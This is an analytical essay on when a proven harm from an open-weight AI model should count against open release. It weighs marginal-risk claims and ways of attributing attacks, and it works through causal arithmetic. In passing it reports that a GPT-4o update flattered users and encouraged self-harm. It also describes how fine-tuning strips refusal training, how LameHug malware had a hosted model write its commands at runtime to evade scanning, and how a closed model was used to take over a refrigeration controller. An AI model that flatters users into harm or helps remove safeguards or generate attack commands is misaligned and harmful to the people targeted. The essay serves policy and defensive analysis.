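# When a proven harm from an open-weight AI model should count against open release

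## What is claimed for open release, and what could count against it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into a response, so a person with a copy of them has a working model. Open release means publishing the weights for general download, as Meta has done with its Llama models, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba with R1 and Qwen, and OpenAI with gpt-oss. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and people use it through a chat application or by sending requests from their own software.

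Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Developers who publish weights tend to withhold the training data and code, and Meta also attaches licence conditions to Llama. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free to use for any purpose. For misuse, the most important difference between these levels is whether outsiders can obtain the weights.

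Whether developers should take that step became a dispute in Washington in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter against restrictions. The think tank CFG has warned that one serious misuse incident could lead to rules that endanger openness altogether, as safety incidents in the nuclear sector reshaped public acceptance and regulation for decades. CFG is predicting a political reaction, but whether an incident would justify such rules depends on what happened and on what the defenders of open release had claimed beforehand.

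### How open weights differ from closed access

Developers cannot recall open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A platform can still take a model down, which deters many casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

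The developer of an open-weight model also cannot watch what people do with it. A closed developer sees the requests that reach its service and can ban an account. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of an open-weight model may run it on their own hardware, on rented general-purpose servers or through a company that specialises in hosting models, and that the developer does not see the use by default in any of these cases. A specialised host knows which models its customers run and could cooperate with the developer. A criminal who uses a host may therefore leave records that help a later investigation, whereas one who runs a private copy need not leave records with anyone.

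Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, sit outside the model, and a user with the weights can choose not to run them. Others are in the weights, mainly as training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can undo that. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, says this takes dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. The institute and its research partners found that removing dangerous material before training was over ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards. A model cannot recall what it never learned, although a user can still give it the missing documents.

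Besides removing a model's refusals, users can train it for a new task, good or bad, and publish the result. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 derivatives of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which people without that skill can download the unsafe version. The cost of computing still keeps most people from running or altering the very largest models.

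Closed models can be misused too. Users get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, and some developers of closed models sell access to fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards. A fair comparison is between open-weight models and closed services as they actually perform.

### Three claims in defence of open release

Defenders of open release make three claims of quite different strength, sometimes in the same article. They can be called the no-harm, marginal-risk and net-benefit claims.

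The no-harm claim is that open weights will enable no serious harm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to making it in December 2023. In Business Insider's *Meta's chief AI scientist says terrorists and rogue states aren't going to...* (2023), he argues that terrorists would need 2,000 specialised chips in a place nobody could detect, along with the money and talent to use them. By 2026 the wording was milder. In a keynote at a United Nations event, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun calls the cyber and bioweapon dangers "very widely overstated", which leaves open that they are real. In their June 2026 op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Nathan Lambert and Xu ask whether open source leads to more safety or security concerns and answer "Not quite", but they accept that open models at the frontier of capability are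 worth monitoring. Few people still seem to defend the claim in its strict form.

The claim that open release will never cause serious harm is also the easiest to refute, since one case disproves it. The only room for dispute is over what counts as "serious". Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that people had already used open models to make sexual images of real people without consent, with "clear, demonstrated harm" to the victims. If that harm is serious, the claim was already false by then. People who still hold it must mean something larger, such as mass deaths or the loss of a power grid, and should state that threshold before the next case.

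The marginal-risk claim is narrower: in a given domain, open weights add little to the risk that closed models, earlier open models and other tools already create. AI Frontiers published a version of it in August 2025, in a guest commentary that found little evidence of open models causing a material rise in catastrophic risk over the baseline. The programmer who blogs as antirez makes a related comparison, calling open weights the mildest of the AI risks and predicting that the first serious incident will happen inside a closed laboratory. (If it does, that will say something about closed laboratories and rather little about open weights.)

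To judge whether an incident counts against the marginal-risk claim, investigators must compare what the attacker did with an open model to what the same attacker would have done without it, and they can observe only the first. If a closed chatbot or an ordinary hacking tool would have served as well, the damage is real but is not evidence against the claim. Even a modest harm can count heavily against it if the person responsible had no other way to cause it. A single case of this kind still shows only that the added risk is above zero. Showing that the added risk is large takes either many such cases or one case of enormous size.

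The net-benefit claim is that open release does more good than harm. Its main current statement is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. The signatories say that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give cyber defenders models as good as the attackers'. They also concede that there are "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. LeCun made a more political argument at the United Nations, that culture and democracy suffer if a handful of companies' systems come to filter everyone's information.

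An example of harm does not refute the claim that open release does more good than harm, because that claim already concedes some harm. The harm has to be weighed against the benefits, along with an estimate of how often it will recur, and it overturns the claim by itself only if it is larger than the whole surplus of benefits. A count that leaves out harms closed models would have enabled anyway should also leave out services they would have provided anyway.

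Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. He agreed with much of its economic case and opposed banning open weights as a category, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testing before release to settle such questions. The letter refers instead to "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". The signatories do not discuss a drawback of this standard. By the time someone demonstrates a harm from an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw the model, so the evidence can only improve decisions about later ones.

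### Measuring what a release adds

The most developed method for testing the marginal-risk claim comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from the way computer security specialists model threats. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would work, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, as it would be without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, technical and legal.
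4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once the existing risk and defences are in view.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, with new measures or changes to old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had other tools, such as programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it fails. Defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no defence that looked easy. Image editors and face-swapping programs had also existed for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced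 over 100,000 such pictures. But open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a chosen person, and once somebody had shared the fine-tuned model, a novice could use it on a laptop.

The cybersecurity verdict needs redoing. It dates from the time of Llama 2 and depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better models not shifting the advantage to attackers. In August 2026 Semafor reported a British government analysis that put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The method has held up better than the verdict. Its designers applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The gaps did not make those six studies wrong, but none of them could show an increase in risk without further evidence.

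The marginal risk of an open release depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the tools available today, closed models, or a hypothetical restricted release of the same model. A release may add a great deal of risk compared with a web search and almost none compared with a closed service whose filters often fail. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about marginal risk because they are using different baselines.

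The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk in much the same way, as the extent to which a release raises risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies. It cautions that estimating the effect of a model already in use is complex and depends on context, and that small increases can compound. Hypothetically, if ten successive releases each raised the yearly risk of some harm by 5% over the one before, each might pass as marginal, but the risk would end up 63% higher. Updating the baseline with each release hides this total increase, so a fair test of the marginal-risk claim over several years has to use a baseline from one fixed date.

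There is little evidence to put into any of these comparisons. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose relative to closed ones, and Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against baselines. The six steps also do not produce a release decision. Their designers say that the steps include no way to weigh risks against benefits and leave out dangers nobody has thought of. The steps can test the marginal-risk claim, but they supply only the risk side of the net-benefit claim.

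### One model, a class of models, or the practice

A harm might count against a particular model, a class of models or open release as a whole, and each broader claim requires more evidence.

Suppose an attacker uses a released model to cause harm that its developer could have prevented by filtering the training data. The harm counts against releasing that model without the filtering, but not necessarily against releasing a rival model whose developer did filter the data.

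A harm counts against a whole class of models only if it comes from something they share, such as a level of skill at hacking or the ability to produce realistic nudity. Most serious proposals deal with classes of models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier and vary the scrutiny with capability, with the most testing for models ahead of the best closed ones and little for those well behind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed, with a model opened only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Anthropic's Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

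An objection to open release itself has to depend on one of the features that distinguish open weights: the developer cannot recall the model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards or modify it freely. If a fraudster asks an open model to correct the grammar of an email, and any closed chatbot would have done the same, openness played no part in the crime. Openness did play a part if an extortionist fine-tuned away a refusal that closed services enforce, or kept using a model after its developer had discovered the danger and wanted to withdraw it. Even a clear case of this kind involving a very capable model does not weaken the case for releasing small, weak ones.

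### What makes a domain able to supply a falsifying case

A falsifying case is an event that a stated claim in favour of open release rules out. Some domains of misuse could produce one more easily than others, and five features account for most of the difference.

Severity matters most to the net-benefit claim. A successful email scam, however well documented, is too small to matter when weighed against the economic value of open models, but a pandemic would matter. In a domain where even the worst event would do only moderate harm, it would take a large number of events to change the balance.

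Reversibility here means whether the damage can be undone, not the release. A company with offline backups can rebuild its systems after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image can have it taken down from one site but may never know whether copies remain elsewhere. Waiting for proof before changing policy is much harder to defend when the damage is permanent.

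Defences adapt at very different speeds. Programmers can sometimes repair a software flaw soon after learning of it. But Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other countermeasures would take years even in the best case. Tse and colleagues account for this difference in their threshold for unacceptable risk, so the same model can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how resilient the society is. Where defences adapt quickly, a harm may be a reason to delay a release by some months and give defenders early access, but not to withhold the model altogether. Little is known about how fast defences adapt, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether most measures for social resilience work against AI-related harms.

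The marginal-risk claim depends on what else attackers could have used. If they had several other ways to get the same result, an incident with an open model provides little evidence about what openness added. Closed models are often among those alternatives. Semafor, citing the New York Times, noted that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with AI that was mostly closed. Alternatives also change over time, and a model that was the only means to some end in January may have a dozen equivalents by December. The comparison therefore has to use what the attacker could get at the time of the incident.

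Finally, someone has to be able to tell that the model was used. Use of open-weight models is generally hard to trace, because a private copy sends no record to the developer and users can strip out the watermarks that some developers put in a model's output. Tracing is easier when attackers go through a host or leave the model's files or instructions behind. Closed developers can search their own logs for abuse and publish what they find, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private machine, so a count of known incidents will probably understate the share that involves open models. A lack of traced cases is therefore weak support for the no-harm claim or the marginal-risk claim in any domain where a trace is unlikely to survive.

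## Proving that a model was used: LameHug, PromptLock and the French refrigeration attacks

Before anyone can work out what an open-weight model added to an attack, somebody has to show that the attacker used one. Public accounts of an incident often mix well-founded facts with guesses, and six questions help to separate them:

1. Did the harm occur?
2. Who caused it?
3. Did they use an AI model?
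4. Which model?
5. By what access route did they reach it: their own copy, a third-party host or the developer's service?
6. What work did the model do?

A harm is verified once public evidence answers the first four questions. The access route matters because it determines whether anyone could have kept records of the use or cut off the attacker's access. What the model did matters because "AI-powered attack" can mean that a model corrected one email or that it ran an entire intrusion.

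Each question needs its own evidence. Proof that a government ordered an attack isn't evidence of what software its hackers used, but people who are confident in one answer easily become more confident in the others. Investigators rarely get the answers in this order. Someone who finds a suspicious program may learn within hours which model it calls, without knowing whether the program ever hurt anyone.

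### LameHug: a known model with little to do

In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug, which someone was sending from a compromised email account. Analysts linked it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), two engineers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, explained how it worked.

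Malware normally contains its harmful instructions, and antivirus software looks for them. LameHug, a Python program, instead contained descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. Once running on a victim's computer, it sent these descriptions to Hugging Face, which runs models for customers as well as sharing them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model for writing code, turned the descriptions into commands, which LameHug then executed. A scan of the file would have found no harmful code, because the model wrote that code only after LameHug was running.

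The same design made the model easy to identify. A program that calls a hosted model has to specify the model and where it is hosted, so anyone with a copy of LameHug could find the answers to the fourth and fifth questions in it. The attackers reached the model through a company rather than running a private copy, and the company could have refused their requests if it had recognised their purpose. In that respect, LameHug resembles the abuse of a closed service more than the untraceable private use that critics of open release fear most.

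Gianpaolo Russo, one of the MITRE engineers, called the operation "fairly primitive". Human operators had scripted all of the control, and the model did only low-level work. Russo thought the campaign was a pilot, and MITRE had already built a nearly identical prototype in its own laboratory. The model was still useful to the attackers, since generating commands on demand helped them avoid detection. But Infosecurity Magazine describes how the malware spread and worked without reporting what anyone lost to it. Without a documented loss, there is little to weigh against open release, even if it is certain which model was used.

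LameHug is evidence of intent, because it shows that by July 2025 a state group had tried building an open-weight language model into malware. When the MITRE team first drafted its conference talk, Russo knew of no publicly documented malware of this kind and worried that the audience would take the subject for science fiction.

### PromptLock: malware without a victim

A month later the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Samples had been uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. PromptLock sent prepared prompts to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had released that month, and ran the scripts that the model returned. The scripts could search a computer for valuable files, copy them off the machine and encrypt them. PromptLock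 reached the model through Ollama, free software for running models on one's own computer, so no provider may have had a record of the requests.

Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a prototype for an academic study and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. It had no victims. Until the researchers explained that the program was theirs, it seemed close to the case that critics of open release had been expecting, in which a freely downloadable American model, running privately, writes ransomware.

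ESET's technical analysis was largely right, and the company had cautioned that the program looked like a proof of concept. Many headline writers wrongly inferred from a malicious program that a malicious person was behind it. A file can show what its author designed it to do, but proving that somebody used it on a victim takes a compromised computer, a ransom note or a complaint to the police. PromptLock is therefore evidence of capability, as laboratory tests are, and should not be on a list of harms from open-weight models.

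It also shows that identifying a model can depend heavily on an attacker's design choices. LameHug and PromptLock both called a model while they ran, so both had to contain its name. If their developers had used the same models to write the scripts beforehand and shipped only the finished code, neither program would have contained any reference to AI. Preparing code in advance is simpler and more reliable, and criminals have no obvious reason to avoid it. Malware that names its model may well be a small and unrepresentative part of the malware that models have helped to write.

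### The French refrigeration attacks: documented damage and an unnamed model

On the night of October 11 to 12, 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France and forced the units to defrost. A normal defrost cycle briefly warms a freezer to melt its ice. The attackers stretched the cycle from one hour to eight so that alarms would come too late, according to Báo Mới (2026), a Vietnamese news site, and temperatures in some places reached about 50°C. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, also lists small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, and counts at least 15 fires. One supermarket owner thought the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros. Small hydroelectric plants were targets too, with "moderate effects", according to KJZZ's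 *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

So the harm occurred, and on a far larger scale than with LameHug or PromptLock, although the total cost is still a rough guess. A second wave in early November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, as well as refrigerators at the French blood service, where staff had to move blood to other cold stores. France has not formally blamed anyone for the second wave, and some accounts treat the two waves as one.

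On November 9 the French authorities blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026), the finding came from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the military's cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign and domestic intelligence services. They published five pages of reasons. The National's *Inside Iran’s cyber-hacking operations* (2026) lists the main ones as digital infrastructure that the unit had used before, a scanning tool called Fofa, traces of Farsi, and claims about the attack on CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit. *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack* (Ronald and Bairin, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor also cited internet addresses that pointed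 to devices in Iran.

Some of these indicators are weak, because anyone can use a public scanning tool or plant a few words of Farsi. In its survey of the previous year's threats, ANSSI warned that attackers now share tools and methods, and that they publicize their claims of responsibility, which are not always sincere. The reused infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion, but three people told it that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. Iran rejects the accusation. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, accepts that the methods match earlier Iranian operations but thinks the choice of targets looks more Russian. In The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), she suggests that a third state could have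 hired the unit. The evidence against Shahid Kaveh looks fairly strong, but it is less clear who wanted the attack.

Three days after the French announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the attacks to a Chinese AI model. At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, he mentioned the refrigerators of 150 French grocery stores and said, "That was a Chinese model." The fuller account in The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* includes a general warning that Chinese models lack guardrails, but it does not name the model or describe how the Iranians got access to it or what they did with it. The figure of 150 also differs from the French count. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) called the claim not yet independently substantiated, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times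 quoted a professor who also objected to the lack of technical evidence. Both governments had an interest in the matter. Bessent was about to fly to Asia for talks with Chinese officials that would cover AI, and Chinese state media would presumably have denied the claim whether or not it was true.

ANSSI's public statements point to a simpler explanation. Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026) reproduces an early statement in which the agency identified the compromised controllers as Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell models and did not mention AI. On October 21 the agency's director general, Vincent Strubel, told a French Senate committee how the attackers had got in. Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* quotes him as blaming elementary failings, such as weak passwords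 and refrigeration equipment connected directly to the internet. He also ruled out the security flaws researchers had published in Danfoss systems as the cause. None of the indicators that journalists have reported from the November document is an AI model. ANSSI does follow attackers' use of AI, and its *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026) treats AI-derived capabilities as part of the development of attackers' tools.

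The only Chinese product in the French account is Fofa, which searches the public internet for connected devices, in this case refrigeration units. Bessent or an adviser may have wrongly described this scanning tool as a Chinese AI model. That is speculation, and American intelligence agencies may also know something they have not published. If so, the French report is a fair standard for what they could release. Within a month of the attack, it gave outsiders specific indicators to examine. An equally short statement with details such as the model's name, a few recovered prompts and the service that hosted it would provide evidence for the claim.

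ANSSI's silence about AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the attackers used it. ANSSI's investigators could examine the controllers and parts of the attackers' infrastructure, but if a member of the unit had asked a model on a private computer to write a script, the request would have left no trace in either place. ANSSI was therefore likely to be silent whether or not the attackers used AI.

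The simplicity of the attack is relevant to the sixth question. The hackers needed to find exposed controllers, get past weak passwords or none, and change a setting. The security company Censys counted 2,991 exposed Danfoss control panels on October 11, 1,825 of them in France, and Danfoss had stopped supporting two of the affected product lines in 2021 and 2016, according to Báo Mới. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Shahid Kaveh already had scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell industrial equipment in June 2024. A model might have saved such a unit some hours of work on a script for Danfoss controllers, but it is hard to see what else it could have contributed.

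A laboratory test done after the attack has little bearing on Bessent's claim. The security company Claroty gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, the publicly available software of a Danfoss controller, references to known flaws in it and some analysis tools. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* (2026) reports that the researchers gained the highest level of control over the device in 28 minutes, for about six dollars. They had to redirect the model when it went wrong while trying to get past the login, and give it a better tool. The magazine adds that the test does not establish that the attackers used AI. The test also used flaws that Claroty had published in August, whereas Strubel's evidence was that the attackers had not gone in through the published flaws. And since the model was closed, the test offers no reason to single out open weights.

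"A Chinese model" also doesn't have to mean an open-weight one. Chinese developers publish the weights of many models but sell access to others without releasing their weights, and an Iranian hacker could use either kind. Even if Bessent's claim was entirely accurate, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could have monitored the use or cut it off, which is what matters for a decision about releasing weights.

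### Ranking the evidence

Better evidence would settle cases like this one, but the types of evidence investigators are likely to find vary a lot in what they can prove.

A seized device is the best evidence that a model was used. A laptop or server in police hands may hold the model's files, timestamped prompts and answers, and other data linking the machine to a person. If the weights are unaltered, an investigator can match their digital fingerprint exactly to a published release. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, but the model's structure and any accompanying files will often still reveal its origin. Possession alone proves little, since millions of people have downloaded these models for ordinary reasons, so the prompts are stronger evidence than the weights. After a biological attack, a seized device might be the only evidence that a model had helped, because the organism would carry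 no trace of the advice its maker received. However, police can rarely seize devices from a state's hackers, and France is unlikely to gain access to a computer in Tehran.

A developer or host may have records of which account sent which requests to which model and when, and it can compare them with the timeline of an attack. These records are at least as good as a seized device for establishing which model was used. They are weaker evidence of who used it, because that person may have paid with a stolen card or used someone else's account. Outsiders can seldom check the records, because the provider decides what to publish and has its own reputation to protect. Some hosts also keep the content of requests only briefly, if at all.

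Attackers sometimes leave one of their own servers open to the internet by mistake, which lets researchers copy its files. A good find includes the settings of the agent framework (the software that gives a model tools and lets it carry out multi-step tasks), lists of targets, and full transcripts like those from the ARTEX intrusions of 2026. These files are the most detailed evidence of a model's work. But they seldom identify the server's owner, and somebody could have planted or edited them, so researchers need to confirm with the victims that the recorded break-ins took place. A settings file that specifies the model is also better evidence than a transcript in which the model names itself, because developers often train models on text from other models, and the resulting models sometimes give the wrong name.

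Prompts recovered from malware, as in LameHug and PromptLock, can identify the model and the intended access route with near certainty. They rank lower because they show what the program was designed to do, but not whether it ran on a victim's machine, whether the model returned usable commands, or whether a criminal was involved, which was not the case with PromptLock.

The style of the code is the weakest evidence. Analysts sometimes infer the use of AI from unusually thorough comments, tidy structure or a reference to a software library that does not exist. These features can justify a suspicion that some model helped, but analysts cannot reliably tell from them which of dozens of models trained on similar material it was, or how the attacker accessed it. Some programmers also comment their code thoroughly without AI, and a cautious attacker can delete the comments.

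Two weaker kinds of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If a prompt recovered from malware matches a request in a host's records, and the times agree to the second, there is little doubt that the model was used. The value of an official's statement depends on which kind of evidence it rests on, so it has no fixed place in the order. Nobody outside the American government can tell what evidence Bessent's statement rests on.

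### Why the known cases lean towards closed models

Any count of known cases is distorted because developers of closed models can search their logs for misuse, while private copies leave no logs for a developer to search. Misuse of a private copy comes to light only if police seize the machine, the attacker makes a mistake or the malware contains the model's name.

A hypothetical example gives an idea of the possible size of the distortion. Suppose criminals carry out 200 attacks with the help of AI, 100 with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. Suppose too that investigators identify the model in 40% of the closed cases and 5% of the private ones. The public record will then hold 40 closed cases and 5 open ones. Open-weight models will account for 11% of the known cases and half of the real ones. More generally, if *s* is the true share of attacks that involve private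 copies, and *p* and *c* are the chances of identifying the model in a private and a closed case, then

known share = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

Calculating the true share from the known share requires the ratio of *p* to *c*, and nobody has a good estimate of that ratio.

The problem comes from private copies rather than open weights as such, since hosted use like LameHug's can leave records. Other factors can make open models overrepresented in the record. A closed developer may keep an embarrassing case to itself. Any outside researcher can publish, without permission, on malware that contains an open model's name. And when AI policy is part of a trade rivalry, a suspected link to a Chinese model will attract attention that a link to an American one might not. On balance, the record probably still understates private use of open-weight models, but nobody knows by how much.

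The bias affects which kinds of cases come to light, as well as how many. Attackers who call a hosted model from inside their malware, or leave a server open, are not very careful, and their operations may be crude in other ways too. The known cases could therefore make attackers who misuse open-weight models look less capable than they are. An attack by a competent group with a private copy and finished scripts would be recorded, if at all, as an ordinary attack with no mention of AI.

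Poor detection of attacks that use open-weight models does not make any single unproven case more likely to be one. The refrigeration attacks involved a capable state unit, at a time when Chinese models were freely available, and there is no log for anyone to check. These facts do not show that a model was used, because the same is true of almost any attack by a capable state unit since good open-weight models appeared, including those in which nobody used one.

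## Calculating what the model added

Suppose the French police had found a laptop belonging to the refrigeration hackers, with a Chinese open-weight model on it and the prompts used to write the defrosting script. That would prove which model the attackers used, but not that it made any difference, because the attack was so simple that they might have thawed the freezers without it.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

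English and American courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this "but-for" test appeals to people because it seems to pick out something they care about, whether the act made a difference to the outcome. For an AI-assisted attack, the question is whether it would have succeeded without the model.

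The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own to cause the harm. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Ben would have died if only one of them had fired, so by the but-for test neither of them killed him.

Open-weight models can easily be in the same position. If an attacker has downloaded two models and either could have written the script, taking away one changes nothing, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model was unnecessary. Applying the test to both models together, or to every open-weight model of that ability, solves this problem. An incident may then count against releasing a class of models even though it does not count against releasing any single one.

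Some companies have written the narrow version into their policies. Meta's February 2025 safety framework treated a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading of that definition, the second of two equally dangerous models could never qualify.

When either of two wrongdoers' acts would have been enough to cause a harm, courts hold both liable, even though neither act was necessary. If one cause does the damage before a second can take effect, they attribute the harm to the first. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions, but in some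 jurisdictions all five would be liable.

These rules determine who is responsible for a past harm, whereas a release policy is meant to prevent future ones. If the attacker had an equally good alternative to the model, the developer can still deserve blame for the harm, but the harm is poor evidence for withholding weights.

### The probability of necessity

Investigators can seldom answer the but-for question with a plain yes or no. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, replace it with a probability. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that a harm which did occur, with the suspected cause present, would not have occurred without it. Under two assumptions it has a simple formula:

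PN = 1 − 1/RR

RR, the relative risk, is the rate of harm with the cause divided by the rate without it.

In an invented example, a certain kind of attack succeeds 4% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with a new open-weight model. Of every 10 attacks that succeed with the model, four would have succeeded anyway and six would not. The risk ratio (RR) is 10/4, or 2.5, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 6/10, or 60%. Investigators can't tell from these figures which six attacks depended on the model. If they know nothing else about a successful attack, there is a 60% chance that it did.

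The calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that attackers with and without the model would have done equally well if neither group had had it. That may well be false. If skilled criminals adopt new models first, part of the gap between 4% and 10% comes from their skill, and the 60% estimate is too high.

Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a trial that assigns the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with it and 14 without it, so the formula gives a PN of 12.5%. Outside the trial, patients choose for themselves, and 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Suppose there are 2,000 such patients, half of them users. Based on the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took the drug. But 28 non-users died, so none of the users would have died without the drug. Both users who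 died must therefore have died because of it, and the true PN is 100%.

A laboratory study of AI misuse could mislead in the same way. If researchers give a model to randomly chosen volunteers, they measure its average benefit. But the people who choose an open-weight model for a real attack may be mostly those who could not manage without it, and the average would understate how much it helped them.

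The other assumption is that the cause never prevents the harm. A model can spoil an attack, for instance by suggesting a command that does not exist and so alerting the victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of AI on nine types of cyberattack. In two of them, espionage by the most capable state groups and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI available at the time. The paper gives as reasons that the tools would get in the way and might mislead their users. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the method, since most of the estimates came from language models playing the role of experts, and these often gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures they started from.

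Without the second assumption, the formula no longer gives an exact answer, but Tian and Pearl prove that PN must still lie between two limits. If *a* is the success rate with the model and *b* the lower rate without it, and there is no confounding, then

(*a* − *b*)/*a* ≤ PN ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)/*a*

The lower limit is still 1 − 1/RR. In the example, PN is between 60% and 100%. It would be 100% if the model ruined all four attacks that would have worked without it and made ten others succeed that would have failed. So if the model sometimes hinders attackers, more of the successes depend on it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing something about how the cause works can narrow the limits further. An investigator who knew which step of an attack the model had carried out might be able to narrow them this way.

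### The doubling of risk in American courts

American courts have used this arithmetic for decades in cases about drugs, implants and chemicals. A person who sues must normally show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, which means a probability above 50%. PN passes 50% when RR passes 2, so many judges have asked for studies showing that exposure at least doubles the risk. In a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants, quoted on the legal blog Tortini, the court explained that at a relative risk of exactly 2 the product accounts for as many cases as all other causes combined. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists other such decisions. In one, the court considered a relative risk of 1.24, which corresponds to a PN of about 19%, too small to take seriously as proof of causation.

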